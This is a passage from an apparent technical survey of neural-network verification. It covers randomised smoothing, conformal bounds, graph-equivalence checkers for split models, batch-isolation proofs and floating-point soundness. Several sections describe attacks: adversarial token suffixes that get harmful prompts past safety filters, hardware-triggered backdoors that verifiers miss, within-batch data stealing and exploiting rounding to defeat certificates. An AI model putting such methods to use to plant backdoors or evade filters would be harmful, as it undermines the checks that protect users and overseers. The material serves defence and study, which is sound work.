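| Proof | Operations, roughly | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
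| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify two of the matrices and bound the errors crudely | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof works because the attention output for any input is a weighted mixture of outputs for simpler inputs. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, it is also right on the original one. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, but it leaves nearly 800,000 inputs without a proof.

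The correction in the fourth row again addresses the dependency problem. Suppose one part of the model contributes y to a score and another contributes −y plus a small term, with y in [0, 1]. Bounding each part separately gives a lower bound of about −1 for the total, although the y terms always cancel. The correction moves the average effect of y from one part to the other before computing the bounds.

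In the last row, each simplification introduces a small error that looks like noise. Nobody knows how these errors interact, so the proof must allow for the worst possible combination, which makes the bound too weak to be useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. This would be a serious obstacle for a model with dozens of layers.

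The number of operations might be less of an obstacle. For the second proof, it grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the input length. With 50,000 words and 2,048 positions, that is about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly a week on a GPU that does 10¹⁵ operations per second. But the argument only works for a single attention layer with nothing else around it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

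### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing, the voting method on which CertMoE builds, gives up on analysing the graph. Where CertMoE masks words, the standard form adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy of the input before running the model f on it. If the winning class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, then no change to the input shorter than

> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

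can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. When an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The winning class loses votes fastest if a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates it from the other class. In the example, this boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the input. A move of 1.16 brings the input to the boundary, where the vote is tied.

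The argument works for any f, however large, so the total compute is the number of runs times the compute for one run. The true p₁ is unknown, so the method estimates it from the votes. If f gives 100,000 noisy copies the same class, p₁ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 1.9. Doubling that radius would take more than 500 trillion runs, even if every vote agreed.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sampled votes were misleading, not the fraction of attacks that succeed. If the estimate of p₁ is correct, the certificate covers every change within the radius, including changes an attacker has carefully chosen.

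However, the certificate covers only the vote. Suppose that f contains the eight-pixel backdoor from the previous section. The noise almost always destroys the pattern, so the backdoor doesn't change the vote and the certificate is correct. A user who runs f once on the input without noise is not protected from the backdoor.

The radius is also small for images. An image with 150,528 input values reaches the radius of 1.16 if every value moves by about three-quarters of one brightness step. Adding a white sticker of 20 by 20 pixels to a black background changes the image by about 35, which is about 30 times the radius. f also has to recognise noisy images, which usually means training it on them and accepting lower accuracy on clean ones.

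### Conformal bounds

NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University in the 2026 contest, both offer a statistical mode based on conformal prediction. According to the developers' descriptions in the report by Ladner and colleagues, NNV's version scales better to large networks and inputs than its other methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A simple version of the idea works like this:

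1. Choose a probability distribution over the input set, for example uniform.
2. Run the model on some random inputs and guess a box that contains most of the outputs.
3. Run it on a fresh set of random inputs and record how far each output falls outside the box.
4. Widen the box by the largest distance recorded.
5. Check whether every output in the widened box is safe.

With 4,603 fresh inputs, one can be 99% confident that the widened box contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of the distribution. The same number is enough for a model with a thousand parameters or a hundred billion, so here too the total compute grows only with the compute needed to run the model.

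The 99% is the confidence that the random sample is not misleading, as in smoothing. The 99.9% is the minimum share of inputs that satisfy the property, so up to one in a thousand may violate it. A verifier that answered UNSAT on this basis would be unsound.

When a model has many inputs, the cases that a 99.9% guarantee leaves out can matter a lot. Suppose a model adds 3,072 values that each lie between −1 and 1. For random inputs, the sum falls between about −105 and 105 in 99.9% of cases because the values mostly cancel. But the full range is −3,072 to 3,072, and an attacker can reach either end by setting every value to the same extreme. Similarly, the eight-pixel trigger appears in fewer than 0.1% of random images, so a guarantee that covers 99.9% of them can be correct even if the model has that backdoor.

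### Certificates for language models

Smoothing methods for text delete, mask or replace words, because adding Gaussian noise to a word makes little sense. The resulting certificates can be fragile, as successful attacks on those from CertMoE showed.

The erase-and-check technique gives a firmer guarantee for a narrower claim. It protects a safety filter against an attacker who adds meaningless tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. The system runs the filter on the prompt and on every version with up to d tokens removed from the end, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens at the end, one of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so the system is certain to catch the attack whenever the filter catches the original.

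To guard against an added suffix of up to 20 tokens, the filter must check 21 versions of the prompt. If the extra tokens can be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, guarding against even three of them takes 166,751 checks. The extra checks also block more harmless prompts. With a 1% false-alarm rate per version and independent errors, checking 21 versions would block 19% of harmless prompts, although the real figure is probably lower because the versions are so similar. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter would miss even without the extra tokens.

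Sampling is the most general method. An evaluator defines a distribution of prompts or conversations, runs the model on a random sample and has a judge mark the harmful answers. If the judge marks 3 out of 1,000, the true rate for that distribution is below about 0.8% with 95% confidence, provided the judge is right. This works for any model, including one available only through a company's servers. However, the true rate could still be high enough to produce nearly 8,000 harmful answers in a million such conversations, and the bound doesn't apply to a user who writes prompts that the distribution would almost never produce.

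## Checking the structure of billion-parameter graphs

A model with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers split its matrices, layers and data among hundreds or thousands of GPUs. The split program should compute the same function as the original model. Solvers can now check this for a model with 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as the VGG16 classifier in the verification contest. The proofs show that the two graphs agree, but not that their outputs are good.

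Mistakes in the splitting are common and hard to notice. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, found between 25 and 28 such bugs in the public records of each of three training frameworks. These bugs often don't cause a crash, so training continues with slightly wrong numbers. Comparing the results with an unsplit run is rarely possible at full scale. Even in a small test, the two runs add numbers in a different order and round differently, so their results normally differ somewhat. Developers and users of one framework, Megatron-LM, took months of discussion to track down a single scaling error.

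### A matrix product on two devices

Take the product C = AB of two 2 × 2 matrices. Its entry in row i and column j is

> cᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ

Suppose device 1 holds the first column of A and the first row of B, and device 2 holds the rest. Each device multiplies what it has:

> device 1: pᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ
>
> device 2: qᵢⱼ = aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ

An operation called all-reduce then adds the two results and gives both devices the sum. Since pᵢⱼ + qᵢⱼ is the same expression as cᵢⱼ, the split program is correct for all values of A and B. If a programmer forgets the all-reduce, device 1 continues with pᵢⱼ alone. A solver can then return a counterexample, such as matrices of ones, where p₁₁ = 1 and c₁₁ = 2.

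The weights stay as symbols throughout, so the solver never uses their values. If a ReLU follows the product, the ReLUs in the two graphs receive equal inputs, so their outputs are equal whether each neuron is on or off. A bound-propagation tool would have to work out which state each neuron is in. The outputs are equal by congruence, the principle that u = v implies f(u) = f(v) for any operation f. Congruence also applies to softmax, normalisation and multiplicative gates, without relaxation. Even a model with a million unstable neurons needs no case splits, provided that matching neurons receive equal inputs.

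The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is equivalent to a single absolute-value node, but regrouping sums cannot show this. A prover has to split on the sign of x or already have the identity as a rule. A structural check that treats weights as symbols also cannot prove claims that depend on particular weights. If an engineer deletes a branch because its trained weights are almost zero, the check will report a difference, because the two graphs differ for most other weights.

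### Capturing the graphs and matching their tensors

The verifier first needs the two computation graphs it will compare. Lu and colleagues built their tool, also called TrainVerify, on nnScaler, a framework that turns a model written for one GPU into a plan for running it on many. nnScaler produces a single-device plan, which serves as the reference, and a multi-device plan to check against it. PyTorch, which most researchers use to write their models, normally records only the operations that lead to the output. A training step also computes gradients and updates the weights, so TrainVerify adds those operations to both graphs.

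The verifier also has to know which tensors correspond. (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a matrix.) TrainVerify gets this from a record called lineage. In the example, the lineage of A records that its two pieces go side by side, and the lineage of C records that the two partial results must be added. Many frameworks discard this information after splitting the model, so developers may have to change the framework before they can verify its plans.

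In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe Scalify, a tool that checks models that run on Amazon's AI chips. They changed the compiler to log how it splits each input, and Scalify derives the relations between later tensors automatically.

### Cutting the graph where values must agree

The full expression for a deep model's output would be far too long for any solver. TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages at the tensors that have lineage. For each stage, it proves that if the inputs match, the outputs match. It checks many stages at the same time, and the model passes only if every stage does.

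This is assume-guarantee reasoning, as in the previous section, but the condition at each cut is exact equality, so no precision is lost however many blocks are chained together. CoVeNN can lose precision because its boxes can widen from block to block.

Transformers also repeat the same layer many times with different weights, so one proof with symbolic weights can cover all the repetitions. Scalify computes a fingerprint for each matching pair of subgraphs and reuses the earlier result when the fingerprint recurs. TrainVerify checks every layer separately, which takes longer but allows for plans that split some layers differently from others.

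A badly placed cut can make a correct program fail verification. If an optimisation moves an operation from the end of one layer to the start of the next, the two graphs have the same output but different values at the boundary between the layers, so Scalify may fail to verify them. Scalify is sound but incomplete, so its failure to verify a graph isn't proof of a bug.

### Shrinking the tensors

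A single stage can still contain millions of values. In a product with an inner dimension of 16,384, every entry is a sum of 16,384 terms. But all the entries follow the same pattern, so TrainVerify replaces the tensors with smaller ones that preserve it. The inner dimension on each device must be at least two, because otherwise there would be no addition to check. If the program rearranges N columns into P groups of Q, then P × Q = N must still hold after shrinking. An optimiser finds the smallest sizes that meet all such constraints. With eight devices and two entries on each, the inner dimension shrinks from 16,384 to 16.

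The proof that shrinking is valid starts from a general form for these operations:

> y[i] = θ(x[τ(i)])

Here θ is the formula for one output entry, and τ(i) lists the positions of the input entries that the formula uses for output position i. In a matrix product C = AB, θ multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the results, and τ picks out a row of A and a column of B. Moving down one row in C always moves τ down one row in A. Each position in τ(i) is therefore a constant plus a fixed step for each unit of i, so τ is affine.

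Let f be the original operation and g the split version. Suppose a solver proves that they agree for all input values at every output position whose coordinates are 0 or 1. The rest of the argument has three steps:

1. At position 0, the formulas of f and g give the same result for all inputs, so they are the same formula, apart perhaps from the order of their arguments.
2. Agreement at the neighbouring positions shows that f and g also read the same entries there. Their index functions therefore have the same starting point and the same steps.
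3. Two affine functions with the same starting point and steps are equal everywhere, just as two straight lines through the same two points are. So f and g agree at every position, whatever the size of the tensor.

Sums need a separate argument by induction. If two ways of combining numbers agree on every pair, and neither order nor grouping matters, they agree on any longer list.

The theorem applies only to operations with this regular form. If a program treated position 5,000 differently from all the others, a check at positions 0 and 1 would miss the difference. Attention masks, word-embedding lookups and the top-k selection in a router don't fit the basic form, so Lu and colleagues handle them separately.

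TrainVerify passes the shrunken stages to Z3, the same solver that timed out on physics models with about a hundred parameters. It first uses Z3 only to simplify the two expressions and check whether they become identical. If they don't, it runs a full search.

### Keeping every equivalent form

Scalify mostly avoids SMT solving by rewriting one graph into the other. A rewrite rule replaces a piece of a graph with an equal piece, but the order of the replacements can matter. Take the expression (a × 2)/2. If a program first replaces a × 2 with a + a, there are no longer two 2s to cancel. Equality saturation avoids this problem by keeping every form that it finds. It stores them in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions into classes:

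1. Put both computation graphs into one e-graph and merge the inputs that correspond.
2. Wherever a rule applies, add the new form without deleting the old one.
3. Merge the classes of the two forms, then merge any operations that now have equal inputs.
4. Repeat until the rules produce nothing new or the program reaches a limit.
5. If the outputs of the two graphs are in the same class, the graphs are equivalent.

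The number of forms can grow exponentially. When Zulkifli and colleagues tried to process an 8-billion-parameter model without cutting it into pieces, they ran out of computing resources.

Scalify keeps the e-graph small partly by recording facts about whole tensors. For the product on two devices, it records that A and B are "sharded" (split) along matching dimensions. It then applies a rule that the product of such tensors is "partial", meaning that the devices' results still have to be added. Under another rule, an all-reduce with addition completes a partial result. The length of the proof doesn't depend on the size of the matrices or the number of devices.

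Changes of layout are harder to follow because two tensors can have the same shape but different contents. For example, a 2 × 3 tensor might have the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Swapping its rows and columns gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6). Reading its numbers in order into three rows of two gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6). Both results are 3 × 2 tensors, so using the wrong one causes no error message.

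Amazon's Transformers NeuronX library had a bug that mixed up the order of the texts and the words within them. Scalify detects such bugs by naming each dimension and following the names through every reshape and transpose.

### Are the rules themselves correct?

Scalify's developers wrote its 25 general rules by hand, and a single false rule can produce a false proof.

*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an SMT solver to prove rewrite rules for tensors of any size and any number of dimensions. Testing a rule on one kind of tensor isn't enough. For example, one incorrect rule treats two procedures as equal. The first takes the first half of a tensor along each dimension, rounding up, and the second takes every second entry along each dimension. Both then set to zero every entry that is past the first position in all dimensions. The results always match for vectors, because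 only the shared first entry is kept, but they can differ for matrices, because the rest of the first row and column is kept too.

On the list (1, 2, 3), the first procedure selects (1, 2) and the second selects (1, 3), but both end with (1, 0). On a table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the first gives rows (1, 2) and (4, 0), while the second gives (1, 3) and (7, 0), so the rule that holds for lists fails for tables.

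For each rule, TensorRight computes a limit such that if the rule holds for every number of dimensions up to that limit, it holds for any number. The solver treats the size of each dimension as an unknown integer, so each proof also covers every size.

Arora and colleagues applied this to 175 rules from XLA, a compiler that Google and others use for neural networks. They could express 121 of the rules and proved 115 of those, almost all within a second. Two earlier automatic systems proved 6 and 16 of the rules, and only for tensors of fixed size.

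XLA's developers had restricted some rules because the general case was too complicated. In a code comment about combining two kinds of padding, they wrote that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a more general version of that rule, but it can't express reshapes, which is where the NeuronX layout bug occurred. Its proofs cover only a description of each rule, not the compiler code that applies it.

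Hand-written rules are less practical when the two graphs come from different programmers. Hugging Face's Transformers library provides reference versions of many open models, and vLLM runs the same models faster, using different operations and custom GPU programs. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, built a tool called Emerge that finds the rules as it goes:

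1. Match the inputs and weights of the two graphs by comparing their values, allowing for changes of layout such as a transposed matrix.
2. Run both graphs on the same input and look for intermediate values that agree to within a tolerance.
3. For each such pair, propose a general rule that would make the two operations equal.
4. Prove the rule with an SMT solver if possible, and otherwise test it on random inputs.
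5. Add the rule to the e-graph, merge the two operations and continue until the outputs are in the same class.

In GPT-2, one implementation cuts a tensor into pieces of width 512 and the other cuts it into three equal pieces. The solver proves that the two splits are the same when the total width is 1,536. This condition is necessary because, at a width of 2,048, the first implementation would produce four pieces and the second would still produce three.

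Some of the results are weaker than proofs. In the same model, for example, vLLM computes attention in a single custom operation whose inner workings don't appear in the graph, so Emerge only tests the rule that relates it to the reference version. If the operation went wrong only on a very narrow set of inputs, as a network with an eight-pixel trigger does, random tests would almost certainly miss the error.

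Weight matching may be another weak point. By default, Emerge accepts values that agree within an absolute or relative tolerance of 0.01, so it could treat two slightly different weight matrices as the same. A user who wants a proof should check which rules and matches the result depends on. Zhan and colleagues make the rules and their verdicts available for this purpose.

Hryniewska-Guzik, Comblik and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Graph Superoptimization Transfer?*, describe the same choice for a program that searches for versions of a graph that run faster on a Huawei chip. Their rule-based checker can reject a correct version because nobody has written a rule that justifies it. Their alternative needs no such rules. It compares fingerprints from simplified runs of the two graphs, but matching fingerprints are only evidence of equivalence. They used the rule-based checker by default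 because computing the fingerprints was too slow.

### Sizes, times and bugs

The table lists the published times for the two systems that check splitting. The Llama and DeepSeek models are large language models. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts in each layer.

| Tool | Model | Program checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Training step on 512 GPUs | 0.2 hours |
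| TrainVerify | Llama 3, 405 billion | Training step on 8,192 GPUs | 8.0 hours |
| TrainVerify | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | Training step on 2,048 GPUs | 9.0 hours |
| Scalify | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Inference on 32 cores | 48 seconds |
| Scalify | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Inference on 32 cores | 2 min 37 s |
| Scalify | Mixtral 8x22B | Inference on 32 cores | 3 min 1 s |

The number of parameters has little effect on these times. The larger Llama 3.1 model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smaller one, but only 126 layers compared with 32, and Scalify takes about three times as long to check it. TrainVerify's time doesn't depend on the width of the layers or the length of the text, but it increases with the number of devices because each device adds its own copies of the tensors.

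Zulkifli and colleagues say that TrainVerify takes days on the 405-billion-parameter model, but Lu and colleagues report 8.0 hours. Neither time can be fairly compared with Scalify's, because TrainVerify checks gradients and weight updates across thousands of GPUs, whereas Scalify's tests covered only inference on 32 cores. However, TrainVerify also had more powerful hardware. It ran on a server with 1.34 terabytes of memory, while Scalify ran on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes.

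The TrainVerify and Scalify teams tested their tools on known bugs they had recreated. TrainVerify caught all 14, each within a minute. Scalify caught 17 of 19, and the other two occurred outside the graphs it examines. Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs in model implementations.

The tools also found new bugs. TrainVerify exposed three kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler. In one, the plan split a text between devices but didn't split the table of token positions to match. If a text of 2,000 tokens were cut in half, the model would treat token 1,001 as the first. The other two kinds had not yet produced wrong results. Scalify found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's software, and developers confirmed eight that Emerge had found.

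Scalify also helps locate bugs. It finds operations that it couldn't verify even though all their inputs had passed, and reports the lines of code that produced them. If an all-reduce is missing, Scalify points to the later addition that uses the incomplete result, so a programmer still has to work out what is missing.

### Expert routing and data-dependent branches

If both graphs apply the same top-k operation to the same scores, they choose the same experts for every input, so an equivalence check doesn't have to consider the many possible routes through the experts. It still has to show that the split program combines the experts' outputs correctly.

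In the Mixtral graphs, the single-device version adds the experts' contributions one after another. In the split version, each device adds its own experts' contributions, and an all-reduce then sums the devices' totals. Scalify tracks which terms each running total contains, so it doesn't need a separate rule for every number of experts. With eight experts on four devices, for example, each device's total would contain two terms, and the all-reduce would combine them into the full set of eight.

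TrainVerify treats experts on different devices as pieces of one large tensor. Its result for DeepSeek-V3 may leave out an important part of the program, the routing of tokens to experts. To reduce communication, training programs for such models often restrict each token to experts on some of the machines. The original model has no such restriction, so the two programs can send the same token to different experts and are not equivalent. TrainVerify lets the user remove the restriction from the graph before the check, but the proof then covers only the rest of the plan and not the routing that actually runs. TrainVerify offers a similar option for a normalisation step that many programs compute separately on each device instead of over the whole batch.

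Some programs decide at run time which piece of code to execute. If the graph computes both results and selects one, the selection is an ordinary operation and congruence applies. But if the capture tool records only the path taken by one example input, the proof doesn't cover inputs that take the other path. Emerge compares captured graphs without loops, so it has the same limitation. The problem hardly arises for TensorRight, which proves rules about a few operations at a time.

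### What an equivalence proof leaves open

An equivalence check is useful against someone who adds a branch while converting or splitting a trusted model, because the graphs then no longer match. If the reference model already has a hidden branch or gives dangerous answers, a perfect copy does too, and the check passes. The check also can't detect a backdoor in the weights, since both graphs use the same weights.

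TrainVerify takes both the reference plan and the plan under test from nnScaler, so an error made before the splitting could appear in both and go undetected. Lu and colleagues also rewrote 40 operations by hand in symbolic form, and a mistake in one of these could hide a difference between the plans. They don't verify the GPU programs that carry out each operation.

All these proofs ignore rounding. Its effect is usually small, but it may not be with a router, because a tiny rounding difference can change which expert runs when two have almost the same score. Scalify does check whether the two graphs use the same number format at each point, and one of the new bugs it found was a format mismatch.

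### Keeping users' data apart

Some structural properties can be checked without a reference graph. One is non-interference, which means that each user's output in a batch depends only on that user's input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* presents the attacks mentioned earlier and a tool, the Batch Isolation Checker, that can prove non-interference by following labels through the graph.

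Each user gets a number. For every value in the network, the tool keeps the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. User 2's input starts with the label (2, 2). When an operation combines two values, their labels combine as

> (l₁, h₁) ⋆ (l₂, h₂) = (min(l₁, l₂), max(h₁, h₂))

so combining values from users 2 and 5 gives (2, 5). The weights have the label (+∞, −∞), which leaves any other label unchanged. At the end, the tool checks that every part of user 2's output still has the label (2, 2). The label (2, 5) doesn't show whether users 3 and 4 also had an influence, but any label with two different numbers is already a warning. Keeping two numbers takes much less memory than keeping a full list of users for every value.

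The check can raise false alarms. For example, it labels x₂ + x₅ − x₅ as (2, 5), although the expression always equals x₂. But if a model passes, it has no path by which one user's data could reach another's output. The check detects such a path even if an attacker has put a gate on it and protected the gate's trigger with cryptography, because the tool doesn't need to determine whether the gate can open.

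The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, scanned 1,680 ONNX model files from Hugging Face. The tool proved 361 free of leaks between users and flagged 269. The other 1,050 received neither verdict. To get a verdict, a file first had to pass several steps, including fixing all tensor sizes, identifying the batch dimension and finding a label rule for every operation. Even the most complex models took less than half an hour.

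All 269 warnings came from an operation called DynamicQuantizeLinear, not from an attack. These models round their values to 256 levels to save memory, and the operation chooses the levels from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If one user's values lie between 0 and 1 and are processed alone, the levels are about 0.004 apart. If another user in the batch has a value of 100, the levels are about 0.39 apart, and the first user's 0.1 and 0.15 both become 0. The second user's data has changed the first user's result, although exploiting this to steal data may be difficult.

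Some expert routers cause similar leaks. Routers usually pick experts for each token, but in expert-choice routing they pick tokens for each expert from the whole batch. One user's tokens can then displace another's, and earlier studies have shown that an attacker can use this to extract data, though inefficiently.

Each of the 361 proofs applies only to the tensor sizes used in the scan. An attacker could build a model that mixes users' data only at a particular batch size, so a company has to repeat the check for every size it uses. The tool can't yet handle models whose tensor sizes depend on the data.

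## Checking the proof and the program that runs

Verifiers usually treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, and a compiler may have rearranged its operations since the proof. The verifier is also a large program with bugs of its own. A property reported as proved can therefore fail to hold for the deployed network, even if the property was well chosen and the method is mathematically correct.

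### How the order of addition changes a result

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), the format can represent only even numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Adding the same four numbers from left to right can then give two different answers:

> 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 2
>
> 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

Shorter formats have this problem with much smaller numbers. Adding 1 has no effect on 2,048 in the standard 16-bit format, or on 16 in a common 8-bit format, which is one reason chips usually add up products in a wider format. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the program processes together, and can change from run to run.

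Rounding can also make a true property false. The function x/(1 + |x|) always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 as x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the limits contain the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness would require the limits to contain whatever the deployed program outputs.

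In the example, a verifier that adds in the first order never rounds, so it returns the bounds [2, 2]. These are correct for the exact sum, but a program that adds in the second order outputs 0. A verifier that adds in the second order returns [0, 4], which contains both results. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

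### "Verified" networks with counterexamples

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these errors. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier built on Gurobi, and two image classifiers trained to be robust. Starting from an image that MIPVerify had certified, they took three steps:

1. Dim the image until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
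2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to an error.
3. Repeatedly add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixel values, keeping those that help, until the real program misclassifies the image.

They tested 32 images for each classifier on five PyTorch implementations of the same network, 320 cases in all, and found counterexamples in 82. One implementation, which uses a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. The method searches for images at the edge of what MIPVerify will certify, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are wrong.

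CROWN could not certify any of the dimmed images from the handwritten-digit set because its bounds are looser, which accidentally gave it a safety margin. Jia and Rinard overcame that margin as well by designing a network whose weights let rounding errors determine the result.

Szász and colleagues built backdoors triggered by the machine running the network instead of by the input. Each of their networks contains a neuron that adds up fixed weights, such as 512 ones, a very large number and the negative of that number. The sum depends on the number format or the order of addition, and the network gives wrong answers when the sum matches the attacker's target. One digit classifier classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

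They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks. For the three order triggers, they also ran the networks in eight environments that differed in software library, processor and batch size.

| What opens the backdoor | Environments where it opened | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | The format the attacker chose | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
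| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

With the first order trigger and PyTorch on a GPU, processing ten images at a time instead of one restored the right answers. Szász and colleagues attribute the four detections in the third row to luck, since none of the methods guarantees them.

Two of the tested tools, DeepPoly and DeepZ, are claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic, yet both missed the format trigger and the hardest order trigger. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of PyRAT, a 2026 contest entry, claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. PyRAT was not among the ten tested configurations, and such a claim may cover only theoretical soundness.

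### Leaving room for rounding

A tempting fix is to prove a slightly stronger property than the one needed, for example by verifying robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing if the margin is a guess. It has to exceed a proven limit on the rounding error. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, added directly in any order, a standard limit is about

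> n · 2⁻²⁴ · (the sum of the products' absolute values)

With 50 products no larger than 1, the limit is about 0.00015, which a small network can easily tolerate. With 4,096 such products, the limit is 1 for a single neuron in a single layer. The actual error would almost always be far smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. A verifier that used the limit would also expose the trigger neurons. For the sum of 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, the limit is about 1,000, so the verifier could not rule out that the backdoor opens.

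Another option is to keep the deployed program's arithmetic fixed. If the program always adds in the same order and number format, a verifier that follows the same order and rounding rules is practically sound. The proof then applies only to one version of the software on one kind of chip.

In integer arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't change the result of a sum. A sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit integers fits easily in a 32-bit integer. The proof must then be about the network after rounding to integers, and any floating-point steps between layers still need separate analysis.

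### Planting counterexamples to catch bugs

Developers usually look for bugs in verifiers by comparing the results of several tools. This fails if only one tool can solve a problem, or if two tools share faulty code. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks for which they already knew a counterexample.

Most verifiers start with a quick gradient search for counterexamples, so the planted ones had to be hard to find. For each network, the researchers chose ten random inputs and placed one counterexample near the edge of the allowed region around each. They trained the network to misclassify each planted point by only a small margin and to correctly classify every other point that attacks found nearby. Each training step reused the attacks from up to 300 recent rounds, because training against only the newest attacks tended to undo earlier fixes.

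The researchers then ran much stronger attacks and discarded any counterexample these found. Of 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, 206 stayed hidden. The researchers also added an equal number of ordinary questions, so that developers could not simply assume every property was false.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" ten of the false properties when they split on neurons. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which had a bug in average pooling, an operation that slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. If it moved by a different distance, the library returned wrong bounds without any warning. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the bug, since they made the same mistake. The developers have since fixed it.

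The version of Marabou from the 2023 contest reported 29 false properties as proved, 19 of them about vision transformers. In that contest, it had reported as proved every property in a vision-transformer benchmark for which no tool found a counterexample, and the organisers later found those results unsound. Its developers suspect a problem in how it uses Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

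The other tools made no false claims, but this is only weak evidence that they are sound. They often ran out of time, even though the largest inputs had just 75 values, and a run that ends without an answer can't reveal a soundness bug. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* states publicly that every question in the contest version has a counterexample. This makes false proofs easy to spot, but a developer who knows it could avoid the penalty by never returning UNSAT on that benchmark.

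A verifier can also check its own bounds with less computation. ACT, an entry in the 2026 contest, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the bounds it computed. A value outside them proves that the bounds are wrong.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding makes it difficult to settle disagreements between tools, even with a counterexample. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. For example, the two-branch network that computes |x| on [−1, 1] satisfies the property y ≤ 1.00005, because y never exceeds 1. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the input limits, x = 1.0001 passes as a counterexample. One tool could then earn points for proving the property and another for refuting it.

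Under the stricter 2026 rules described by Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly, so x = 1.0001 no longer counts if x must be at most 1. The organisers ignore the tool's reported output and run the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. If the resulting output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that answered UNSAT loses points.

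If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the answer goes into a separate class. In the example, x = 1 gives y = 1, which is 0.00005 short. The tool gets full points, so contradictory answers can still both score, but a near miss no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

The reference program also rounds, so a property can hold in exact arithmetic and still have a valid counterexample under these rules. A verifier that correctly proved the property over the real numbers would then lose points, but the counterexample is a real failure for someone who runs the model in ONNX Runtime.

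The 2026 results list 955 answers from Agate as incorrect or missing a counterexample, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. These are not all false proofs. Agate's developer attributes some of the tool's poor performance to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

### A proof that a small program can check

Vibecheck, which finished second in the contest, is not on that list. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. If every UNSAT answer came with a certificate, nobody would have to trust a verifier's code, whether it was written by people or with the help of AI.

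Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe certificates that record the search as a tree. Each fork is a case split, and each leaf contains a list of numbers, called Farkas coefficients, that combines the linear equations into an obvious contradiction. Take the query y > 1.2 for the two-branch network, in the case where the left neuron is on. Its equations are

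> a − x = 0,  b + x = 0,  y − p − q = 0,  p − a = 0

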